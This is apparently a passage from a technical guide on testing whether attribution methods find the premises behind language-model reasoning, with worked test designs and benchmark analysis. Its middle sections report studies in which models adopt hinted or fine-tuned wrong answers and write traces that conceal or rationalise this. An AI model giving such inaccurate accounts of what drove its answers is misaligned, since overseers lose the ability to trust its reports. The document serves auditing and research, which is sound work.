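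The boundary also relies on forced answers, the technique that missed the decisive sentence in the base-16 problem. The boundary marks where the text becomes sufficient to produce the answer, but an earlier plan may have already decided the outcome.

Scalena and colleagues kept only reasoning traces that made a clear difference to the model's answer. They dropped traces where the model was right without any reasoning, and those where reasoning raised its confidence in the correct answer by less than 0.5. On easier questions, the whole trace could have no effect on the answer.

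A model may restate some premises while checking an answer it has already settled on. This can distort prompt attribution, because a propagated score may credit those premises for steps that came too late to affect the answer. Recalculating the scores on a trace cut off at the point where the answer was settled would show whether the ranking depends on those later steps.

### Answers recalled from memory

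A model may also recall an answer from training and then write reasoning to fit it. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Retrieval?*, set the two routes against each other in 11 reasoning models, using multiple-choice questions that each model had answered correctly. (By retrieval they mean recall from the model's own memory, not finding text in a prompt.)

To test the influence of reasoning, the researchers added a misleading cue to the model's trace, such as a claim that a reliable expert favours option B. To test memory, they fine-tuned the model to associate a question with a wrong answer, then let it reason as usual. Each intervention changed some answers in every setting. When the cue and the implanted memory pointed to different wrong answers, a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 gave the cued answer 37.8% of the time and the implanted answer 38.1%.

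Both interventions affected larger models less than smaller ones, and models trained by reinforcement learning less than distilled ones. They also had less effect on mathematics and logic questions. Wang and colleagues interpret resistance to the cue as confidence in the original reasoning, but a model whose answers did not depend on its written reasoning would also resist the cue.

Sometimes the fine-tuned model gave the implanted answer and wrote a trace that argued for it, most often when it was a distilled model. A check on the trace alone could miss this, because changing the written steps may change the answer even though the steps came from memory instead of the premises. Propagated attribution would still assign credit to the prompt. Changing a premise and regenerating the trace would expose the problem, because the answer would stay the same.

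Evidence from inside the model also suggests that the routes are distinct. Wang and colleagues identified the 5% of attention heads whose activity best predicted which route determined the answer. Replacing these heads' activations with those from the model before fine-tuning restored the original answer in 87.2% of cases, compared with 5.3% for random heads.

These percentages don't show how often models recall answers in normal use. The implanted memories came from eight rounds of fine-tuning on the wrong answer and could be stronger or weaker than a model's memory of a benchmark question in its training data.

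### Asking the model what it relied on

Asking the model which premises it used would be much easier than any of these interventions, but it may be less accurate. In the AttriCoT comparison, models prompted to rank the important steps did much worse than removal. The rule-learning experiments don't show whether models can report their premises accurately, because there the models only had to find a justification for a given answer.

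Hints give a clearer test because the tester knows when a hint changed the answer. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 open-weight reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions, with and without hints towards a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases, the model switched to the hinted answer. Depending on the model, the trace acknowledged relying on the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of these cases.

These rates depend heavily on how the traces are judged. The acknowledgment rate across all cases was 69.7% with one language model as judge and 82.6% with keyword matching backed by a panel of three other models. The hint also appeared less often in the final answers users see than in the traces. By a rougher keyword count, it was in about 87.5% of traces but only about 28.6% of final answers.

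*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that a hint may affect the answer through the written reasoning even if the reasoning never mentions it. The hint may have changed which facts the model wrote down, and those facts may have led to the answer. Leaving out the hint is therefore weak evidence that the written reasoning had no effect on the answer.

Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, also count how often models credit a suggestion that did not influence their answer. They treat a user's suggestion as influential if the model gives the suggested answer when it sees the suggestion, but gives that answer at most once in four attempts without it. They score models by balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on influential and non-influential suggestions, so a model that always credits the suggestion gets 0.50. Eleven frontier models scored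 between 0.50 and 0.66. Nine disclosed at most 31% of influential suggestions. GPT-5 mini disclosed 71%, but also credited 65% of non-influential ones.

Training can make models more accurate about what they relied on. Zhou and colleagues had models answer questions, tested each answer by removing the suggestion or other source, and corrected the model's closing statement of what it had relied on. Fine-tuning on these corrected responses raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 0.49 to 0.86, and three other open models reached 0.85 to 0.90. Training Qwen3-8B to acknowledge the suggestion in its reasoning brought accuracy there to 0.74 but left accuracy in the final answer's account at 0.50.

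The improvement only partly extends to new situations. A model trained only on user suggestions became worse at reporting its use of tool outputs, with its score falling from 0.72 to 0.53. When the prompt contained two conflicting sources, the fully trained models scored 0.75 to 0.79. Zhou and colleagues didn't test answers that combine several sources, and auditing multi-premise reasoning would need that test.

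### An order for the checks

The swap should come first, because it tests whether the answer depends on a premise at all and needs only a few runs. An auditor could proceed as follows:

1. Change the premise with the highest propagated score, and have the model write a new trace and answer several times. If the answer changes as it should, go to step 3.
2. If the answer stays the same, remove every premise that bears on it. If the model still gives the answer, it probably recalled or guessed it, and neither direct nor propagated scores explain where it came from. If the answer now changes, the prompt probably contains the same information elsewhere, so change all the copies together and start again.
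3. Run the two mixed versions, with the steps cut before they first state the answer. If the answer follows the steps, the propagated score for that premise has support. If it follows the prompt, use direct attribution, calculated on the prompt without the trace so that copied conclusions don't absorb the credit. If both versions have an effect, report the direct and indirect parts separately.
4. Find the commitment boundary and recalculate the propagated scores on the trace up to that point. If the ranking of premises changes, the original ranking depended partly on steps written after the answer was settled, and the shorter trace is the better guide.
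5. If the decision is important enough to justify the cost, resample from the few steps that carry most of the credit. When a step seems to have no effect, check whether its content reappears later before dismissing the premises behind it.

The model's own account can suggest premises to try in step 1, particularly ones with low attribution scores, but it can't replace the swap.

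## Running a test of transfer from retrieval to reasoning

Most published comparisons between retrieval and reasoning change several things at once, such as the text, the number of relevant sentences and the form of the answer. A tester can avoid this by asking both kinds of question about the same text, so that only the question changes.

### Deciding what to claim

The tester should first decide whether the claim is about one method's level of performance or the ranking of several methods, because the two need different evidence. A claim about level needs a pass mark set in advance. For example, the method might have to score every needed sentence above every irrelevant one on at least 90% of reasoning prompts. A few hundred prompts are enough to test this.

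A ranking claim is about a set of methods, so it needs many methods as well as many prompts. Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree. If there are $n$ methods and $d_i$ is the difference between method $i$'s rank on retrieval and its rank on reasoning, then

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

The correlation is 1 if the order is the same, −1 if it is reversed, and near 0 if the two rankings are unrelated.

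### One text and five questions

With a few more sentences, the locker text can support questions of increasing difficulty:

> Ana's locker number is 14. Ben's locker number is 20. The shed code is the same as Ana's locker number. The pool code is Ana's locker number plus 3. The gym code is the pool code plus 4.

| Question | Answer | Sentences needed | What the question adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is Ana's locker number? | 14 | 1 | Retrieval only |
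| What are Ana's and Ben's locker numbers? | 14 and 20 | 1, 2 | A second place to look |
| What is the shed code? | 14 | 1, 3 | A link between two sentences |
| What is the pool code? | 17 | 1, 4 | A link and a calculation |
| What is the gym code? | 21 | 1, 4, 5 | Another step |

The main comparison is between Ana's locker number (retrieval) and the pool code (reasoning). Both questions use the same text, and both answers are two-digit numbers. But the pool code depends on two sentences instead of one, and that difference alone could lower a method's score.

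The other questions help to separate these causes. If a method does worse on two locker numbers than on one, it has trouble when several places in the text are relevant, even without reasoning. If it does worse still on the shed code, the difficulty is probably the link between sentences. A further drop on the pool code suggests that the calculation is also a problem, since 17 doesn't appear in the text.

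Some models split numbers into single digits, so 14 and 17 both start with the token "1". For these models, the tester should explain the final digit or use numbers that differ in the first digit.

Earlier papers have asked both retrieval and reasoning questions about one text. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026), in *Not All Needles Are Found*, inserted invented facts into Balzac's *La Comédie humaine* and scored literal extraction separately from inference. Under a standard prompt, Claude 4.5 Haiku averaged 78.7% on extraction and 58.5% on inference, while Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged over 98% on both. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024) uses minimal pairs about novels, written by people who had read the books. Both papers test models, but their designs would also work for testing attribution methods.

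### Changing one factor at a time

The tester can then place the five sentences in irrelevant text of a fixed length, at varied positions. Half the prompts should give the rule for the pool code before Ana's number, so that a method can't benefit from a fixed order. From this starting point, each new version should change one factor:

| Factor | Starting version | Changed version |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | Ask for the pool code | Ask for the gym code |
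| Redundancy | Ana's number appears once | Another sentence repeats it |
| Word overlap | "What is the pool code?" | "Which number lets swimmers in?" |
| Written reasoning | The model answers immediately | The model reasons first |
| Distractors | An unrelated essay | Other people's lockers and codes |

In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench*, Jain and Velingker (2026) use this kind of design to test long-context models. In one comparison, they ask for either any sequence of words that meets certain conditions or all such sequences. The text contains only one, so the answer is the same, but most models were much less accurate when asked for all. A small change to the question can therefore change the difficulty even when the text and answer stay the same.

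The retrieval and reasoning tests also need similar distractors. In *The First Drop of Ink*, Gao, Chen and Huang (2026) kept the prompt length fixed and replaced easy filler with passages on the same topic as the question. With Qwen2.5-7B and 128,000-token prompts, the first 10% of such passages caused 58% of the total loss in accuracy on one dataset. Gao and colleagues attribute this to passages that resemble the evidence taking attention away from it. A retrieval test set in an unrelated essay and a reasoning test set among related articles would therefore differ in difficulty even if both questions were equally simple.

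In the version with written reasoning, the tester should calculate both direct and propagated scores on the same prompts. Otherwise a poor result might mean only that the method attributed the answer to the written reasoning and did not trace that reasoning back to the input.

### Checking the answer key with edits

The tester should confirm that the model's answers depend on the sentences in the answer key. Small edits to the text can show this:

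| Edit | Ana's locker number | Pool code |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | 17 |
| Ana's number becomes 15 | 15 | 18 |
| "Plus 3" becomes "plus 5" | 14 | 19 |
| "Plus 3" becomes "minus 3" | 14 | 11 |
| Ben's number becomes 21 | 14 | 17 |

The model should write a new answer after each edit, including a new reasoning trace if it reasons first. If it still answers 17 when Ana's number is 15, the answer key is wrong for that prompt, perhaps because the model followed a default rule. Editing Ben's number checks that the sentence containing it doesn't affect the answer. If the text gives Ana's number twice, the tester has to change both copies together.

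As with the two-rule prompts, changing a fact is a fairer check than deleting it and keeps the prompt readable. The names and numbers should vary between prompts so the model can't learn the answers from examples it has already seen.

The tester should keep a text only if the model passes every edit on both the retrieval and the reasoning question. Filtering the two tasks separately could leave very different sets of prompts. On NeedleBench, a set of long-context tests described below, Qwen2.5-7B scored 98.4% on retrieving one fact from 128,000 tokens but 16.9% on combining several. Separate filtering would therefore keep nearly all the retrieval prompts but only about a sixth of the reasoning prompts, probably the easiest ones. The tester should also report the share of texts removed, because a method tested only on easy problems may fail on harder ones.

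### Baselines that ignore the model

A method may find the right sentences without tracking what the model used. Three simple baselines can help to detect this:

- Uniform scoring gives every sentence the same score, with ties broken at random. Among the five sentences above, it would put the one needed for the locker number first 20% of the time. It would put the two needed for the pool code in the top two 10% of the time.
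- Word overlap scores each sentence by the share of its words that also appear in the question.
- Recency gives higher scores to sentences nearer the end.

A retrieval test can be too easy because a word-overlap baseline can pass it. For "What is Ana's locker number?", the correct sentence shares four of its five words with the question, more than any other sentence does, so the baseline gets a perfect score. For "What is the pool code?", the baseline ranks the sentence about the gym code first and the pool rule second. The sentence with Ana's number ties for last because it shares only the word "is" with the question.

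A method that only matched words would pass the retrieval test but miss a premise on the reasoning test. Comparing each method with the best baseline on the same question would reveal this.

### Existing task sets

Using existing task sets can save work, and it tests whether a result holds beyond one invented example. Most of these sets were designed to measure model accuracy, so they need changes before they can test attribution.

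#### RULER

Hsieh, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *RULER*, generate prompts of any length for four kinds of task: retrieval, following chains of variables, counting words, and answering questions. The retrieval tasks can include several planted numbers, some of them distractors. The variable-tracking task plants statements such as these:

> VAR X1 = 12345, VAR X2 = X1, VAR X3 = X2

The model has to list every variable that has the value 12345. A single answer key of relevant statements doesn't fit every variable in that list, because "X1" depends only on the first statement and "X3" depends on all three. Pan and colleagues count the whole chain as relevant to the full answer.

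A tester could instead ask for the value of X1 and then for the value of X3. Both answers are 12345, but only the second requires following the chain. Changing "X2 = X1" to "X2 = Y1" should change the second answer but not the first.

RULER also puts a worked demonstration at the start of its variable-tracking prompts. In long prompts, the model Yi-34B tended strongly to copy from the text, especially in tasks with a demonstration. The tester should leave the demonstration out or report its share of the attribution separately.

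Hsieh and colleagues acknowledge they haven't shown that variable tracking predicts performance on realistic tasks. They recommend RULER as a convenient check and advise against preferring it to more realistic tests. The same limit applies here, because following a chain of names exercises only a small part of reasoning.

#### HotpotQA in long prompts

RULER can also extend existing question sets by placing the relevant paragraphs among others from the same set. Pan and colleagues used it to extend HotpotQA this way. HotpotQA's text is more natural than a list of variables, and human annotators have marked the evidence.

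The disadvantage is that a model may be able to answer the questions without the text. As Hsieh and colleagues added distracting paragraphs, Yi-34B's accuracy approached its score with no paragraphs. A tester should ask each question without the text and drop those the model answers correctly.

Some multi-hop questions can also be answered by a shortcut that skips one of the facts. *Haystack Engineering* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses MuSiQue instead of HotpotQA, because MuSiQue was designed to be less open to such shortcuts. MuSiQue questions need up to four documents. The edits are still necessary with MuSiQue.

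Judging answers by exact wording can also remove good prompts. Gao and colleagues found that string matching wrongly marked 36 of 200 HotpotQA answers as incorrect, for example because the model wrote "three" instead of "3". They used a language model as judge instead and checked a sample of its decisions by hand.

#### NeedleBench

*NeedleBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) includes a task called the Ancestral Trace Challenge, in which every sentence states a family relationship needed for the answer. The model might have to name someone's eldest ancestor or count the steps between two relatives. The number of facts ranges from 2 to 512.

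This removes the advantage of spotting a sentence that looks out of place. But if every sentence matters, there is no irrelevant text, so the task can't measure how well a method separates relevant text from irrelevant text. It is better suited to checking whether a method gives almost no credit to a fact that is needed.

The number of facts also has to suit the model. Here is the accuracy of three models, in percent:

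| Model | 2 facts | 4 facts | 8 facts | 64 facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75.0 | 37.5 | 7.5 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-distilled Qwen-14B | 100.0 | 62.5 | 37.5 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 87.5 | 90.0 |

Most attribution studies use open models about the size of the first two, and models of that size correctly answer few questions that require combining more than four facts. Newer models may handle longer chains.

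NeedleBench's multi-needle reasoning task is more useful for testing transfer. It puts two to five facts about family relationships into irrelevant essays, so a tester can compare the attribution scores of the facts with those of the surrounding text. The tester could ask for one stated relationship and then for a more distant one that follows from several facts.

*Long-context Language Models Fail in Basic Retrieval Tasks Without Sufficient Reasoning Steps* (2024) argues that NeedleBench's multi-needle retrieval is just several independent retrievals, and that its ancestor-tracing task resembles following a chain of variables. The multi-needle task is therefore a useful control for the number of relevant places in the input, but success on the ancestor task is limited evidence about other kinds of reasoning.

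#### NoLiMa

NoLiMa reduces word overlap between the question and the evidence. In an example from *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025), the planted sentence is "Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House" and the question is which character has been to Dresden. Matching words from the question would be little help in finding the planted sentence.

However, the model needs the fact that the opera house is in Dresden, which isn't in the prompt, so an input attribution method can't give it credit. This makes the task a more direct test of retrieval without matching words than of combining facts from the prompt.

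*The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) adds a second planted sentence in two versions, one consistent with world knowledge and one that contradicts it. The contradictory version would be particularly useful for attribution. If the prompt placed the opera house in Leipzig and the question was who had been to Leipzig, the model could name Yuki only by using the second sentence or guessing.

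### How scores can mislead on reasoning

Even with a good answer key, some common scores behave differently on reasoning and retrieval prompts.

#### Deletion and several premises

Suppose a prompt has five sentences, and two of them, A and B, are relevant to the answer. One method ranks A and B in the top two, while another ranks A first and B last. The table gives idealised deletion scores (lower is better) and insertion scores (higher is better). Insertion starts from the question alone.

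| How A and B combine | Deletion, A and B on top | Deletion, A first and B last | Insertion, A and B on top | Insertion, A first and B last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The answer needs both | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Either is enough | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |

When the answer needs both premises, removing either one reduces the answer's probability to zero, so only the insertion score shows whether the method also found the other. When A and B repeat the same fact, only the deletion score shows whether the method found both copies. Ranking only one copy first gives a deletion score of 0.8, the same as ranking both last, so the method gets no credit for finding just one.

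Pan and colleagues report only deletion scores. A test on reasoning should use both kinds of score, or check directly that every needed sentence outranks the irrelevant ones.

#### Broken text

Replacing prompt tokens with padding can lower the model's output probability either by removing evidence or by making the text incoherent. Padding the same number of randomly chosen irrelevant tokens estimates the second effect.

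Deletion scores favor methods based on deletion, but other methods can still do better. In Pan and colleagues' tests on RULER tasks, information flow routes, a method that deletes nothing, beat leave-one-out on the RISE deletion score in all 11 settings.

#### The old reasoning trace

If the test deletes text from the prompt but keeps the old trace, the model can use the trace to reach the same answer, as may have happened on MATH. For example, a model that has already written "Ana's number is 14" hardly needs the original sentence.

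The alternative is to have the model write a new trace after each deletion and record how often it gives the original answer. With 20 deletion steps and ten samples at each, this takes 200 generations for each pairing of prompt and method. Testing only the first few deletions would reduce this number.

The baseline methods in Pan and colleagues' test explain only the final answer, but the deletion score tracks the probability of the trace and answer together. A baseline can correctly identify what affected the answer directly and still score lower for missing a premise that shaped the trace. A fair test would score each method on the output it explains.

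#### A fixed cut-off

Recovery rate has a ceiling, because it looks only at the top 10% of tokens. If the prompt has $|I|$ tokens and $|G|$ of them are relevant, the highest possible score is about

$$\min\left(1,\; \frac{0.1\,|I|}{|G|}\right)$$

The locker text and its question have roughly 60 tokens, and the two sentences needed for the pool code have about 20. The top 10% contains only six tokens, so even a perfect method can't score above 0.3. If every token in a prompt is relevant, every method scores 0.1, including a random one.

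The same limit may affect HotpotQA. Pan and colleagues used prompts of 1,024 tokens and counted the supporting paragraphs as relevant. If those paragraphs totalled 250 tokens, the maximum score would be about 0.41, and FlashTrace's 0.384 would be close to it. Setting the cut-off to the number of relevant tokens would avoid this limit.

### A ranking test on published results

Pan and colleagues' results on RULER tasks are enough for a rough test of whether rankings transfer. They report recovery rates for six haystack tasks, four variable-tracking tasks and HotpotQA. The means, ranks and correlations below are arithmetic on their published scores and don't appear in their paper. Ranks are in brackets:

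| Method | Haystack tasks | Variable tracking | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information flow routes | 0.336 (1) | 0.187 (2) | 0.268 (3) |
| AttnLRP | 0.192 (2) | 0.204 (1) | 0.189 (5) |
| Leave-one-out | 0.165 (3) | 0.037 (4) | 0.329 (2) |
| Context length probing | 0.153 (4) | 0.063 (3) | 0.335 (1) |
| ReAGent | 0.124 (5) | 0.033 (5) | 0.222 (4) |

Four methods move by one place in the ranking between the haystack tasks and variable tracking, so the squared differences add up to 4 and the correlation is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. For HotpotQA, the squared differences add up to 24 and the correlation is −0.2. The ranking appears to transfer to variable tracking but not to HotpotQA.

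This conclusion depends on the score, however. The same calculation with the two deletion scores gives different results:

| Score | Haystack and variable tracking | Haystack and HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery rate | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| RISE | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| MAS | 0.5 | 0.9 |

By MAS, the ranking transfers better to HotpotQA than to variable tracking. (Given the doubt about Pan and colleagues' MAS formula, these results deserve less weight.)

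Five methods are too few for a firm conclusion. They can be ranked in 120 ways, and eight of those orders would give a correlation of 0.8 or more, so a correlation as high as the one for variable tracking would occur by chance about once in 15 times. With ten methods, even a correlation of about 0.56 or more would be less likely than that to occur by chance.

These figures exclude FlashTrace, the method Pan and colleagues were proposing, because the question is how well the established methods keep their order. Including it raises the recovery-rate correlations to 0.89 and 0.31, but only because it ranks first on all three kinds of task. A ranking test should report results with and without any method designed by the people running the test.

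#### The number of relevant places

The averages combine haystack tasks with two, four and eight planted numbers. Separating them changes the recovery-rate correlations considerably:

| Haystack task | Correlation with variable tracking | Correlation with HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| 2 planted numbers | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| 4 planted numbers | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| 8 planted numbers | 0.9 | −0.4 |

The ranking of attribution methods on two planted numbers predicts their ranking on HotpotQA fairly well, and HotpotQA questions also need two passages. The ranking on eight planted numbers agrees better with the ranking on variable tracking, where some chains are much longer. Even within retrieval, the correlation between the rankings on two and eight planted numbers is only −0.1. This suggests that the number of relevant places in the input may affect the ranking as much as whether the task requires reasoning.

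RULER also has tasks in which several numbers share one name, and these show the same pattern more weakly. When eight numbers share a name instead of two, the correlation with variable tracking rises from 0.5 to 0.6, and the correlation with HotpotQA falls from 0.1 to −0.5.

The result for eight separately named numbers is fragile, though, because the ranking of four of the five methods depends on tiny differences. Those four recover 1.2% or less of the relevant tokens, far below the 10% expected from a random order. The scores may be this low because the question lists all eight names and its tokens take up many of the top places. When eight numbers share one name, the question is shorter, and the methods recover between 7% and 18%. Ranking only the text outside the question would show whether this is the cause.

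#### Differences between the tasks

Length can't explain the changes in ranking, because all the prompts in this comparison were equally long. But the tasks differ in their irrelevant text and in their answers, which are numbers in the haystack tasks, variable names in variable tracking, and usually words in HotpotQA. The HotpotQA results also come from 66 prompts instead of 100.

The unit of attribution may matter more. Pan and colleagues scored whole sentences with leave-one-out, context length probing and ReAGent, but single tokens with the other two methods. Both token-level methods outperform the sentence-level methods on the haystack tasks, but two of the sentence-level methods outperform both of them on HotpotQA.

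Within each group, the order hardly changes. Information flow routes beats AttnLRP on both the haystack tasks and HotpotQA, and ReAGent is last among the sentence-level methods on both. Leave-one-out and context length probing swap places, but their results are close on both. Much of the apparent failure to transfer could therefore come from comparing sentence scores with token scores. Summing the token scores within each sentence before ranking would test this.

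### Reporting the result

A report should give enough detail for readers to tell a failure of the method from a problem with the test. Here is an invented example:

The model passed every edit on 210 of 300 texts. On these, the method ranked all needed sentences above all irrelevant ones in 92% of locker-number prompts and 71% of pool-code prompts. The best baseline did so in 80% and 4%, respectively.

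With 210 texts, the margin of error on 71% is about six percentage points, so the method clearly misses the 90% pass mark. It still does far better than the baseline on the pool code. On the locker number, it beats simple word matching by only 12 points, so the retrieval result alone would have been weak evidence that the method tracked the model.

The report should also state the model, the prompt length, the unit of attribution, the treatment of negative scores, and whether the model reasoned before answering. If it makes a claim about rankings, it should include the scores as well as the correlation, because methods with nearly equal scores can change places by chance. Repeating the calculation on random samples of the prompts would show how stable the ranking is.

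What a result justifies depends on which versions the method passed:

| Result on reasoning prompts | Reasonable use |
|---|---|
| Meets the pass mark and clearly beats every baseline, with and without written reasoning | Finding the premises behind similar answers from the same model |
| Meets the pass mark only when the model answers immediately | Explaining immediate answers |
| Usually finds one needed sentence but misses others | Suggesting where to start making edits |
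| Beats uniform scoring but not word overlap | No more use than a text search |
| Misses the pass mark, but the ranking holds across many methods | Choosing which methods to develop or test further |

Lockers and codes are much simpler than contracts or medical records, so an auditor should repeat the test on a few dozen real documents before using a method on them. In each document, the auditor should change a date or an amount that should affect the answer, then check whether the method had ranked it highly.
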